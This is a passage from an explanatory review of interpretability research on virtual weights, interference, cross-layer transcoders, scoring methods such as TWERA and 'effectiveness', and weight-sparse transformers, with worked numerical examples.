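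Both definitions are hard to apply to a large model. With ten million features there are 100 trillion possible connections, and the second definition requires testing each one. The first requires finding the ideal weights, for example by giving every connection its own parameter and continuing to train. Interference should then fade, but Olah and colleagues note that some of it remains slightly useful if the features are not perfectly clean. Training may also change the features or add connections that the original model never had room for.

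### Is interference just noise?

Interference weights are mostly a distraction for someone who wants to know what a model has learned. Olah and colleagues call them "essentially noise" because they raise the loss or at least do not lower it. But they are real connections that the model uses whenever it runs, so a description that omits them may fail to predict what the model does on an unusual input.

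Olah and colleagues think that interference probably matters much less than real weights for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". They also suggest that whether people can understand a whole model from its weights may depend on whether this claim is true.

Interference calls for caution mainly because it may help cause adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up. In the model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the squares of the weights into one output add up to about 5 if the feature vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread. Changing the features in proportion to these weights, by a total length of 0.1, shifts the input to that output by 0.1 × √5, or 0.22.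 Without superposition, a change of the same length would shift it by only 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled in toy networks as superposition formed. They hesitated to apply this to real networks because adversarial examples have other plausible explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link in both directions in toy networks. More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the evidence was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition, but Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition to see whether vulnerability changed too.

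Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted adversarial attacks from the overlaps between features. They trained small networks to identify the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. A standard attack algorithm found input changes whose cosine similarity with the predicted changes was 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

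The results for image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. With ten classes in two dimensions, the predictions correlated at 0.89 with the actual effects. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. None of these experiments tested the virtual weights of a language model.

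"Noise" may also be the wrong word for interference between correlated features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that this interference can strengthen the signal, especially when the network has few dimensions or training penalises large weights. Elhage and colleagues had already found that networks place correlated features side by side if they cannot put them at right angles. In the pentagon, neighbours 1 and 2 correct each other's outputs when both are active. If they usually occurred together, the weight of 0.31 between them would help more often, although the ideal weight in an identity circuit would still be zero.

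## How are virtual weights used in large models?

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues computed virtual weights for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to several layers. A CLT with 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of feature pairs, and many of the largest weights are interference, so the researchers needed a way to choose which connections to read. They tried using data on which features fire together and focusing on a subject narrow enough to involve only a few thousand features.

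### Cross-layer transcoders

Like a feature in a per-layer transcoder, a CLT feature reads at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for each later one:

```
z^ℓ  =  JumpReLU(W_in^ℓ x^ℓ)
ŷ^ℓ  =  Σ_{k ≤ ℓ}  W_out^{k→ℓ} z^k
```

Here x^ℓ is the stream that layer ℓ reads, and ŷ^ℓ is the CLT's approximation of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the sum of squared errors across all layers, plus a penalty on feature activity.

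The additional decoder vectors help reduce a common repetition of features. In many models, the vectors in the residual stream grow exponentially longer from layer to layer. Normalisation divides by that length, so early information fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature for all of them. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven in per-layer transcoders, made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced it with features in layer 1.

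The virtual weight from source s to target t adds up the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between and takes the dot product with the target's encoder vector:

```
V_ts  =  e_t · Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t}  d_s^ℓ
```

Suppose the source feature reads at layer 3 and the target at layer 6. The sum covers the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5, because anything the source writes at layer 6 or later arrives after the target has read the stream. If the dot products of these vectors with the target's encoder vector are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the virtual weight is 0.4. A target at layer 5 with the same encoder vector would have a virtual weight of 0.5. The virtual weight between CLT features therefore depends on the distance between their layers, while the virtual weight between neurons does not.

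Most of what a CLT feature writes can go to later layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two public CLTs, for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, features that did not resemble a neuron generally had more than 80 percent of their decoder length in later layers. A separate group of neuron-like features in late layers had only about half.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for each model used an average of 88 and 235 active features per token, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5 and 21.7 percent, respectively. Training takes a lot of compute. The researchers estimated that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. Other groups can now start from public CLTs, such as those Google DeepMind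 (2025) released for its Gemma 3 models in Gemma Scope 2. The training method is still changing. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features at each layer vary with the input.

### What counts as a direct connection?

As before, the virtual weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream, not routes through attention heads or other features. But a CLT moves some of the model's computation from routes through other features to the direct route. If several MLP layers amplify "Copenhagen" one after another, the CLT can represent this as one feature that writes to all of them, and that feature's virtual weights then include the whole chain. The shorter paths make graphs easier to read. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

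The shorter CLT graph can also leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The CLT graph did not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions. In its example, the real circuit had two steps, but a CLT reproduced the output perfectly with features in only one layer. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used levels off as a feature's decoder vectors get longer, so writing to one more layer can add less to the penalty than activating one more feature. A large virtual weight between CLT features may therefore stand for several steps in the original model.

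### The "say a game name" feature

One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Ameisen and colleagues listed this feature's largest virtual weights and found that many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. The exceptions included another "say a game name" feature and one for Ultimate frisbee.

To see whether this was typical, they sampled 1,000 features and compared all their virtual weights with how often the connected features fired together in about 150 million tokens of text. Many of the smallest weights connected features that never fired together, as did a significant share of the extremely large positive weights, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile. These weights probably had no effect on that text. The evidence is only suggestive, since the sample may have missed rare texts in which a connection matters. A strong negative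 weight may also be why two features never fire together.

### Weighting by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues corrected for interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features fire. They used two versions, expected residual attribution (ERA) and target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

```
ERA    =  V_ts · E[ z_s · 1(z_t > 0) ]
TWERA  =  V_ts · E[ z_s z_t ] / E[ z_t ]
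```

E is the average over all tokens in a dataset, and 1(z_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average amount the source directly adds to the target's input, counting only tokens where the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic. It also divides by the target's average activation, so that rare targets don't get low scores just because they are rare.

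The table below compares four made-up sources over 1,000 tokens. In each case, the target has activation 2 on ten tokens, activation 1 on twenty others, and is otherwise inactive.

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated feature | 0.9 | Never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Related feature | 0.2 | Activation 5 on the target's ten strongest tokens | 0.01 | 0.5 |
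| Always-active feature | 0.02 | Activation 30 on every token | 0.018 | 0.6 |
| Inhibiting feature | −2 | Only on tokens where it silences the target | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated feature has the largest positive weight, but both scores remove it. The related feature contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1 on each of ten tokens, which averages 0.01 over the 1,000 tokens. Those ten tokens account for half of the target's total activation, so its TWERA is 0.5.

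Ranking by TWERA made the list for the "say a game name" feature much easier to interpret, because it kept the two clearly related features and removed many unrelated ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, following TWERA scores back from features for harmful requests in general led to features for many specific categories of harm. An attribution graph for one harmful prompt would show only the categories active on that prompt.

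The last two rows of the table show where the correction fails. The always-active feature has the highest TWERA despite its tiny weight. It adds 0.6 to the target's input on every token, so the target's threshold can offset it and it does nothing to determine when the target fires. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. The score therefore substantially changes which connections look important, in addition to removing large interference weights.

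A feature that reliably suppresses another rarely fires with it, so a score based on co-activation treats it the same as an unrelated feature. Such connections can be central to a model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and topics suppress "can't answer" features. This connection helps explain when the model answers and when it declines, but a filter based on co-activation could discard it.

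Virtual weights and co-activation statistics each add information to the ranking. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested this on three vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. They trained CLTs on these models and multiplied each virtual weight by the fraction of cases in which both features were active. For each of 50 image classes, they then took the ten upstream features ranked highest by this product and replaced them with their average values. In the image model CLIP, accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, compared with 0.48 when they ranked features by virtual weight alone and 0.50 when they used co-activation alone. The combined score also did the most damage in the other two models, though by smaller margins. Because the test removed whole features, it could not show whether the individual connections were right.

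*Circuit Insights* objects that TWERA depends on the dataset used to compute it. Its method, WeightLens, starts from the raw weights of per-layer transcoders and keeps only extreme outliers. It uses these to guess which tokens activate a feature, then runs the model to check each guess. This produced validated descriptions for 59 percent of features in GPT-2 small, 33 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The check matters because an unusually large weight can still be interference, as the "say a game name" feature shows.

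### Reading every connection for addition

The second remedy is to keep only the features that matter for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form "calc: 36+59=", and kept the features active on at least ten of the prompts. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features and about four million pairs of features in different layers, compared with nearly 50 trillion in the full CLT.

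Addition also makes the features easy to describe. The researchers plotted each feature's activation on a grid with one number along each side, which shows exactly what the feature does on every sum. With these plots, they could interpret most of the connections. The features were of three main types:

- Operand features detect a number in the sum, such as one that ends in 6 or one close to 30.
- Lookup-table features detect a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.
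- Sum features represent a property of the answer, such as ending in 5 or being close to 92.

Operand features feed lookup-table features, which feed sum features. For example, a feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. For 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the answer, and together they give 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

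The lookup-table features are necessary because a feature's input is a sum. Suppose a feature receives one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, and fires when the total f is positive. Then

```
f(1, 4) + f(2, 3)  =  f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)
```

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore cannot detect a total of 5 in one step. Lookup-table features can first detect separate combinations, which a sum feature then collects.

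Restricting the domain handles inhibition better than TWERA does. A feature has to be active on ten of the sums, but two features don't have to be active on the same ones, so a connection through which one inhibits the other can remain in the table. The connection disappears only if the target is inactive on nearly all the sums.

The approach is harder to apply beyond addition, because few subjects have a complete list of possible inputs. Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of ordinary text. They took a lookup feature for 6 + 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the examples. Features for refusals or unfamiliar names have no complete grid of inputs that would reveal such an error. Except in a few cases, Ameisen and colleagues found the connections between features across all inputs "rather difficult to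 understand". They attributed this to interference and the absence of connections through attention heads.

### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns, which earlier graphs held fixed. Like Ge and colleagues, they split each head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, plus terms for the biases and reconstruction errors. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so an analyst knows which heads' scores to examine.

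This second step was difficult with transcoders because the number of routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, where each route passes through at most one head. However, this method loses the linear connections that transcoders provide across MLP layers, so its edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

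The method explained several predictions that the earlier graphs had not. In the text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the relevant heads attended to tokens with features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. This matching is broader than that of the simplest induction heads, which match exact tokens. The researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle name features at "Sally", but only in the input these heads used to compute their attention scores. Claude 3.5 Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. In the question about the end of World War II, the heads attended to the correct option because of its "correct answer" features. They tended to do this somewhat in any context, and more strongly when the text called for a multiple-choice answer.

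Kamath and colleagues also studied how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of one group of heads, which led to "Yes", and lowered those of another, which led to "No". The pair "red" and "banana" did the reverse. Replacing one "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads also helped the model check whether 18 + 5 is 23.

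The method explains attention scores, but a position's share of attention also depends on the scores at other positions. An analyst can inspect those scores, but the method does not automatically find the ones that matter. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text names several aunts. Errors in the autoencoders hid other steps, including much of how the model worked out that 1945 was correct. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a different approach, splitting a head's scores into contributions from two features, one for an item's order and one for its wording, but it also leaves part of the score unexplained.

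Each pair's contribution contains only weights apart from the two activations, and the we ‑only part can serve as a virtual weight for attention. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed it for every pair of features and every head in the next layer of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, without running the models. They used these scores to choose features that should strongly direct a head's attention or attract it, then compared the effect of removing them with the effect of removing other features of similar size. Removing the chosen feature had the larger effect in at least 93 percent of comparisons for features that direct attention, and at least 88 percent for those that attract it.

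These results show that the weights alone are enough to identify features that influence attention, but not to predict how much attention a feature will receive in a given text. Liu and Deng estimated attention shares by dividing attention among all the features in an autoencoder, as if each occupied its own position. In a real text, every position contains many active features, and attention is divided only among the positions in that text.

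## What did scoring the virtual weights of a small language model show?

Ameisen and colleagues suspected that many of the largest virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku were interference, but did not measure how those weights affected the model's loss. Turner, Wu and Batson measured this in a much smaller model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They listed every virtual weight in the model and estimated how much each one changes the output. They then took samples of the weights and worked out whether removing each sampled weight would raise or lower the loss.

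### One layer as six tables of weights

The model has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream is 256 dimensions wide, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It has 2.9 million parameters, 2.1 million of which are in the embedding and unembedding matrices. It has no biases and no normalisation, so products of its weights are exact.

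Turner and colleagues trained the small language model on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss on new text was 3.38 nats (units of loss measured with natural logarithms). A model that gave all 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats, which is 4.94 nats higher.

To get units that are easier to interpret than neurons, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. They added whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce back to the logits, which kept the output identical to the original model's. The model adds a fixed vector for each position to the token's embedding, so they treated the 1,024 positions as inputs alongside the 4,096 tokens, for a total of 5,120 inputs.

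Let W_EP hold the vectors of all the tokens and positions side by side, and let W_in and W_out be the transcoder's reading and writing matrices. Path expansion then gives six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Product | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | W_U W_EP | 4,096 × 5,120 = 20,971,520 |
| Input to feature | W_in W_EP | 4,096 × 5,120 = 20,971,520 |
| Feature to logit | W_U W_out | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
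| Input to logit through a head | W_U W_OV W_EP | 4 × 4,096 × 5,120 = 83,886,080 |
| Input to feature through a head | W_in W_OV W_EP | 4 × 4,096 × 5,120 = 83,886,080 |
| Input to input, for attention scores | W_EPᵀ W_QK W_EP | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104,857,600 |

There are 331,350,016 virtual weights in total, about 115 times the number of parameters. The rewritten model doesn't need frozen attention patterns because it computes the patterns from the last family.

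### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. Turner and colleagues measure this change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They approximate it with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits:

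```
effectiveness  =  ½ E[ Var_p(a) ]
```

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits on a given token, and E is the average over all tokens of text. Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each possible next token counts in proportion to its output probability. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

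If a weight w leads directly to one logit and its source has activation s, the list has a single nonzero entry, sw. Let p be the probability that the model gives to that target token. The average of the list is then p·sw and the average of its squares is p·(sw)², so the variance is (sw)² p(1 − p). This gives

```
effectiveness  =  ½ w² E[ s² p(1 − p) ]
```

For an input token, s is 1 where the token occurs and 0 elsewhere. For a feature, s is the feature's activation. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the target is almost impossible or almost certain, so even a large weight has little effect then.

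Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight into a logit, it also has an exact formula:

```
helpfulness  =  E[ log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))  +  sw · 1(target is the next token) ]
```

Suppose sw is 1 and p is 0.2. The logarithm is then −0.135, so removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 whenever another token comes next. When the target comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by 1 − 0.135 = 0.865. The weight therefore helps only if the target comes next more than 13.5 percent of the time.

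The table below compares this weight with a larger one. Both have a source that occurs once in every 1,000 tokens, with activation 1.

| | Weight | Target's probability | How often the target follows | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight | 3 | 0.00001 | Never | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | −9.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Smaller weight | 1 | 0.2 | 20% of the time | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The larger weight is almost 1,800 times less effective. It also does harm, but very little, because its target stays so improbable.

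Weights into features need a different calculation because a feature can switch on or off. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1, one inhibiting token subtracts 2, and the other inputs add up to 1.5. The feature is inactive, so both a gradient and a co-activation score would give the inhibiting token a score of zero. Without that token's weight, the feature would have an activation of 1.5, so Turner and colleagues instead score the weight by the effect of this change on the logits.

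Removing a weight that affects attention scores moves attention from some positions to others. The effect of this depends on how much the attended position's contribution differs from the average across all positions, because moving attention between positions that contribute the same thing changes nothing.

Effectiveness takes little enough compute to calculate for every weight in this model. In the formula for logits, the average E[s² p(1 − p)] does not contain w, so one pass over the text collects the averages for all pairs of source and target, and multiplying each average by ½w² gives the effectiveness. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens. The resulting scores are quite similar to those from a modified version of ERA, the earlier score based on co-activation.

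Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for weights that do not lead directly to a logit. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and their average effect is so close to zero that establishing even its sign takes a lot of text. For their random samples of weights, the researchers averaged over a billion tokens.

### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

One of the model's correct predictions is the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE, a word that occurs in capitalised paper titles in its training data. The last token before it is "IN". Three paths contribute to the prediction, and none of them ranks "E" first:

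- The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs".
- The attention path gives its highest score to "ely", in lower case.
- The MLP path gives its highest score to "ATION", which would make the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION.

"E" comes first in the total because it is the one continuation that all three paths score fairly highly.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN", ignoring its position, is to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has any effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". The other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that it stays improbable despite the large weight.

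Superposition can explain this weight. For a given unembedding matrix, a single vector of 256 numbers determines all 4,096 direct weights from "IN", so training cannot raise the weights to likely endings without also changing others. Correcting the weight to "utions" would also barely reduce the loss as long as other paths keep that token improbable.

When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks. "T" and "E" ranked first and second, and the other top entries were also plausible upper-case continuations. Sorting by size works badly here partly because the sizes are similar. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the highest.

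This is stronger evidence of interference than earlier findings in language models. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly extracted feature can't explain it. The two definitions of interference also agree on this example, because raising the score of a token that never comes next cannot be useful.

### When the largest weights are the right ones

Size is sometimes a good guide to which virtual weights matter. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of European words, such as "fran". The large positive weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

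Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. Most of the feature's most effective weights are helpful, but some are among its most harmful, because effectiveness measures only how much a weight matters, even if it makes predictions worse.

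For a third feature, the important connections are inhibitory. It is active on line breaks inside blocks of repeated declarations, which are common in languages such as Java and C#. Its weight from the newline token is small, although one would expect it to be strongly positive. The largest positive weights come from positions, and the strongest negative ones come from other whitespace tokens.

The position weights are misleading on their own, because positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The remainder is roughly constant and at most about 30 percent of the input required to activate the feature.

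The signal that the text is code comes through attention, from tokens such as "public" and ");". This signal is about equally strong at newlines and other whitespace, so the direct weights determine whether the feature is active. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the feature's threshold is 3 and attention contributes 5 in both cases. A newline adds 0.2, which gives 5.2, and the feature is active. A tab subtracts 4, which leaves 1, and the feature is inactive. The weights from the whitespace tokens and the newline were the most effective and helpful of the feature's direct inputs, so in this case the researchers found the mechanism through effectiveness rather than size.

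Inhibition matters in the model as a whole too. Negative weights account for about 30 percent of the total effectiveness.

### Removing the least effective weights

These examples all came from individual tokens and features. Turner and colleagues also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights to see how it varies with effectiveness across the model. They chose the sample so that the most effective weights were well represented. The ineffective weights had helpfulness close to zero. Weights in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Size separated helpful from harmful weights much less consistently.

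The researchers then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

Even the last figure is only 1.4 percent of the 4.94 nats that the model gains over guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead damaged the model far more at every level, and was also worse within each family except negative weights from features to logits.

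So most of the virtual weights in this model are dispensable, but the remaining 50 million are still a lot to read for a model with 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1 percent of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the model has parameters, its predictions became much worse.

The pruned model also exists only as a long list of separate virtual weights, not as a smaller version of the original. Each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, so no edit to the stored parameters would remove just one.

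### How many weights are helpful?

To find out whether a better score could leave fewer weights, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 weights. On average, 47.6 percent were helpful, 12.7 percent had no effect, and about 40 percent were harmful. Weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero still made up tens of percent of the sample. But the most helpful 2.43 percent of the sample accounted for 90 percent of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6 percent accounted for 99 percent.

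These figures are compatible because the first is a count of weights and the others depend on the sizes of their effects. For example, 47 out of 100 weights might be helpful, with a total helpfulness of 100. If two of them contributed 45 each, eleven more shared 9, and the remaining 34 shared 1, then two weights would hold 90 percent of the total and 13 would hold 99 percent. In the real sample, the harmful weights were nearly as numerous as the helpful ones, but the helpful ones had about 13 times as much total effect.

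The pruning results are also consistent with this. Losing 1 percent of the helpfulness might worsen performance by roughly 1 percent of the model's 4.94 nats, or 0.05 nats. By that estimate, keeping the best 13.6 percent of weights should worsen performance about as much as keeping the most effective 15 percent did, which the researchers measured at 0.07 nats. Losing 10 percent of the helpfulness would worsen it much more, by around half a nat. These comparisons are rough because the effects of removing single weights do not add up exactly.

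The right figure therefore depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants the main mechanisms could perhaps accept 2.43 percent, or about 8 million weights. That is fewer than three virtual weights for every original parameter, which might be acceptable if each one were easy to understand. A description that nearly matches the model's performance needs about 45 million. Olah and colleagues similarly found that, in their toy model, easily computed scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the loss they accounted for than by how many of the real weights they found.

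### A better filter or better units?

Turner and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably require a better basis, meaning a different set of units to connect. Helpfulness most directly measures whether a single weight matters, and even a perfect ranking by helpfulness would leave tens of millions of weights. Ranking by effectiveness already leaves close to that number, so a more accurate score of the same kind would help little.

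A better basis could help because one regularity may take up a huge number of weights. Suppose that any of 1,000 tokens can end a word and any of 1,000 others can begin the next. Representing this token by token takes a million weights, one for each pair. A single unit for "a word has just ended" would reduce this to 2,000 weights, 1,000 into the unit and 1,000 out of it. Although the million weights would express a single rule, all of them might be helpful, so no filter could remove them without losing something.

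The case against better filters is incomplete in one respect, because helpfulness measures each weight separately and weights can interact. Suppose two sources always occur together, and one adds 2 to a logit while the other subtracts 2. Removing either weight changes the output, so both look important, but removing both changes nothing. Something similar happens with the newline feature's position inputs, which nearly cancel across two routes. A filter that evaluated weights together might therefore keep fewer of them.

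The toy-model results of Arora and colleagues give this some support. Several learned and gradient-based rankings agreed almost perfectly with the effects of single removals, but the one trained to work for subsets of every size did clearly better when many weights were removed at once. A filter that matches the effects of single removals can therefore still be improved, though it is unclear how much ranking the weights jointly would help when there are 331 million of them.

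A smaller set found this way might also be a worse description of the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that if two parts can be removed together but not separately, both are causally important. On this view, a description that omits a cancelling pair gets the output right but leaves out something the model computes. The paper therefore sets a stricter requirement, that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant parts must not change the output, and it searches for combinations that violate it.

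The parts in that paper are simple pieces of the model's own weight matrices, so they are one candidate for a better basis. Turner and colleagues expect interference there too, because virtual weights between such parts still pass through the narrow residual stream. They suggest using effectiveness and helpfulness to recognise a better basis. In a good basis, the great majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few others would be readable.

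### What a one-layer model cannot settle

The model has only one layer and one transcoder, so it has no virtual weights from one feature to another. Every connection the researchers scored starts at an input or ends at a logit, or both. Feature-to-feature connections, which Ameisen and colleagues found hard to read in larger models, could contain more or less interference than these. The model's loss was also still falling when training stopped. In the toy models of Olah and colleagues, longer training made interference more regular, so the weights of a fully trained model might divide differently.

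The transcoder also adds uncertainty. Several of its features are polysemantic, and a feature with two meanings needs helpful connections for both, which could make the model look denser than it is. The scores leave out the correction for the transcoder's errors, so no virtual weight accounts for any computation in that correction. Neither problem affects the direct weights between tokens and logits, the source of the "utions" example.

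The estimates of helpfulness rest on few weights, because the 2.43 percent that hold most of the helpfulness are only about 190 of the 7,765 sampled. A random sample can easily miss the most helpful of the model's 331 million weights, and if it did, helpfulness would be even more concentrated than estimated.

Testing the removal of every weight is already impractical in large models. Olah and colleagues worry that cross-layer transcoders will eventually need billions of features. Even effectiveness is hard to compute for weights that do not lead directly to a logit, so Turner and colleagues still see a use in large models for substitutes that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

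## Can a model be trained or rewritten so that few connections matter?

Turner and colleagues removed 85 percent of the virtual weights in their small model with little loss in performance, but 50 million remained. Pruning a finished model can only keep or remove connections that training has already produced. Other researchers have tried to get fewer connections in the first place. Some train models whose weights are mostly zero, some train models so that each learned feature depends on only a few others, and some split the weight matrices into parts so that the model needs only a few of them for each input.

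### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The embeddings and biases were sparse too. The main exception was a dense table of bigram scores, which they added to the logits so that the sparse weights did not have to store common pairs of tokens.

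Sparse reading and writing weights make most virtual weights exactly zero, because a coordinate of the stream contributes to a virtual weight only if the source writes to it and the reader reads from it. Suppose the stream has 2,048 coordinates, as in most of these models, and each neuron reads from four of them and writes to four, chosen at random. The probability that an earlier neuron writes to a coordinate that a later one reads is then about 4 × 4 / 2,048, or 0.8 percent. Of 8,192 neurons in an earlier layer, only about 64 would connect directly to a given reader, compared with nearly all of them in a dense model. The coordinates aren't random in a trained model, so the real number could be quite different.

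Rotating the residual stream would preserve the zeros in V but not those in the stored matrices. Sparse training therefore gives the stream a privileged basis, so in these models it makes sense to ask what a single coordinate, such as coordinate 17, stands for. Gao and colleagues used RMSNorm because folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the reading weights would make zeros in those weights nonzero.

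A forum post by one of the paper's authors, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the method's big advantage is that it has no interference weights. Neurons that share no coordinate have a virtual weight of zero by construction, but if two unrelated neurons do share one, the virtual weight between them can still be interference. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

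Like bilinear layers, sparse weights require training a new model, but they take far more compute. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed model size, having fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and lowered the loss, perhaps because a wider stream also raises the limit on the rank of V. Gao and colleagues still had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

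### Circuits for single tasks

To test whether sparse models are easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still solve it. A node is a neuron; one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values; or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. They trained an on-off switch for each node and held the switched-off nodes at their average activations. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

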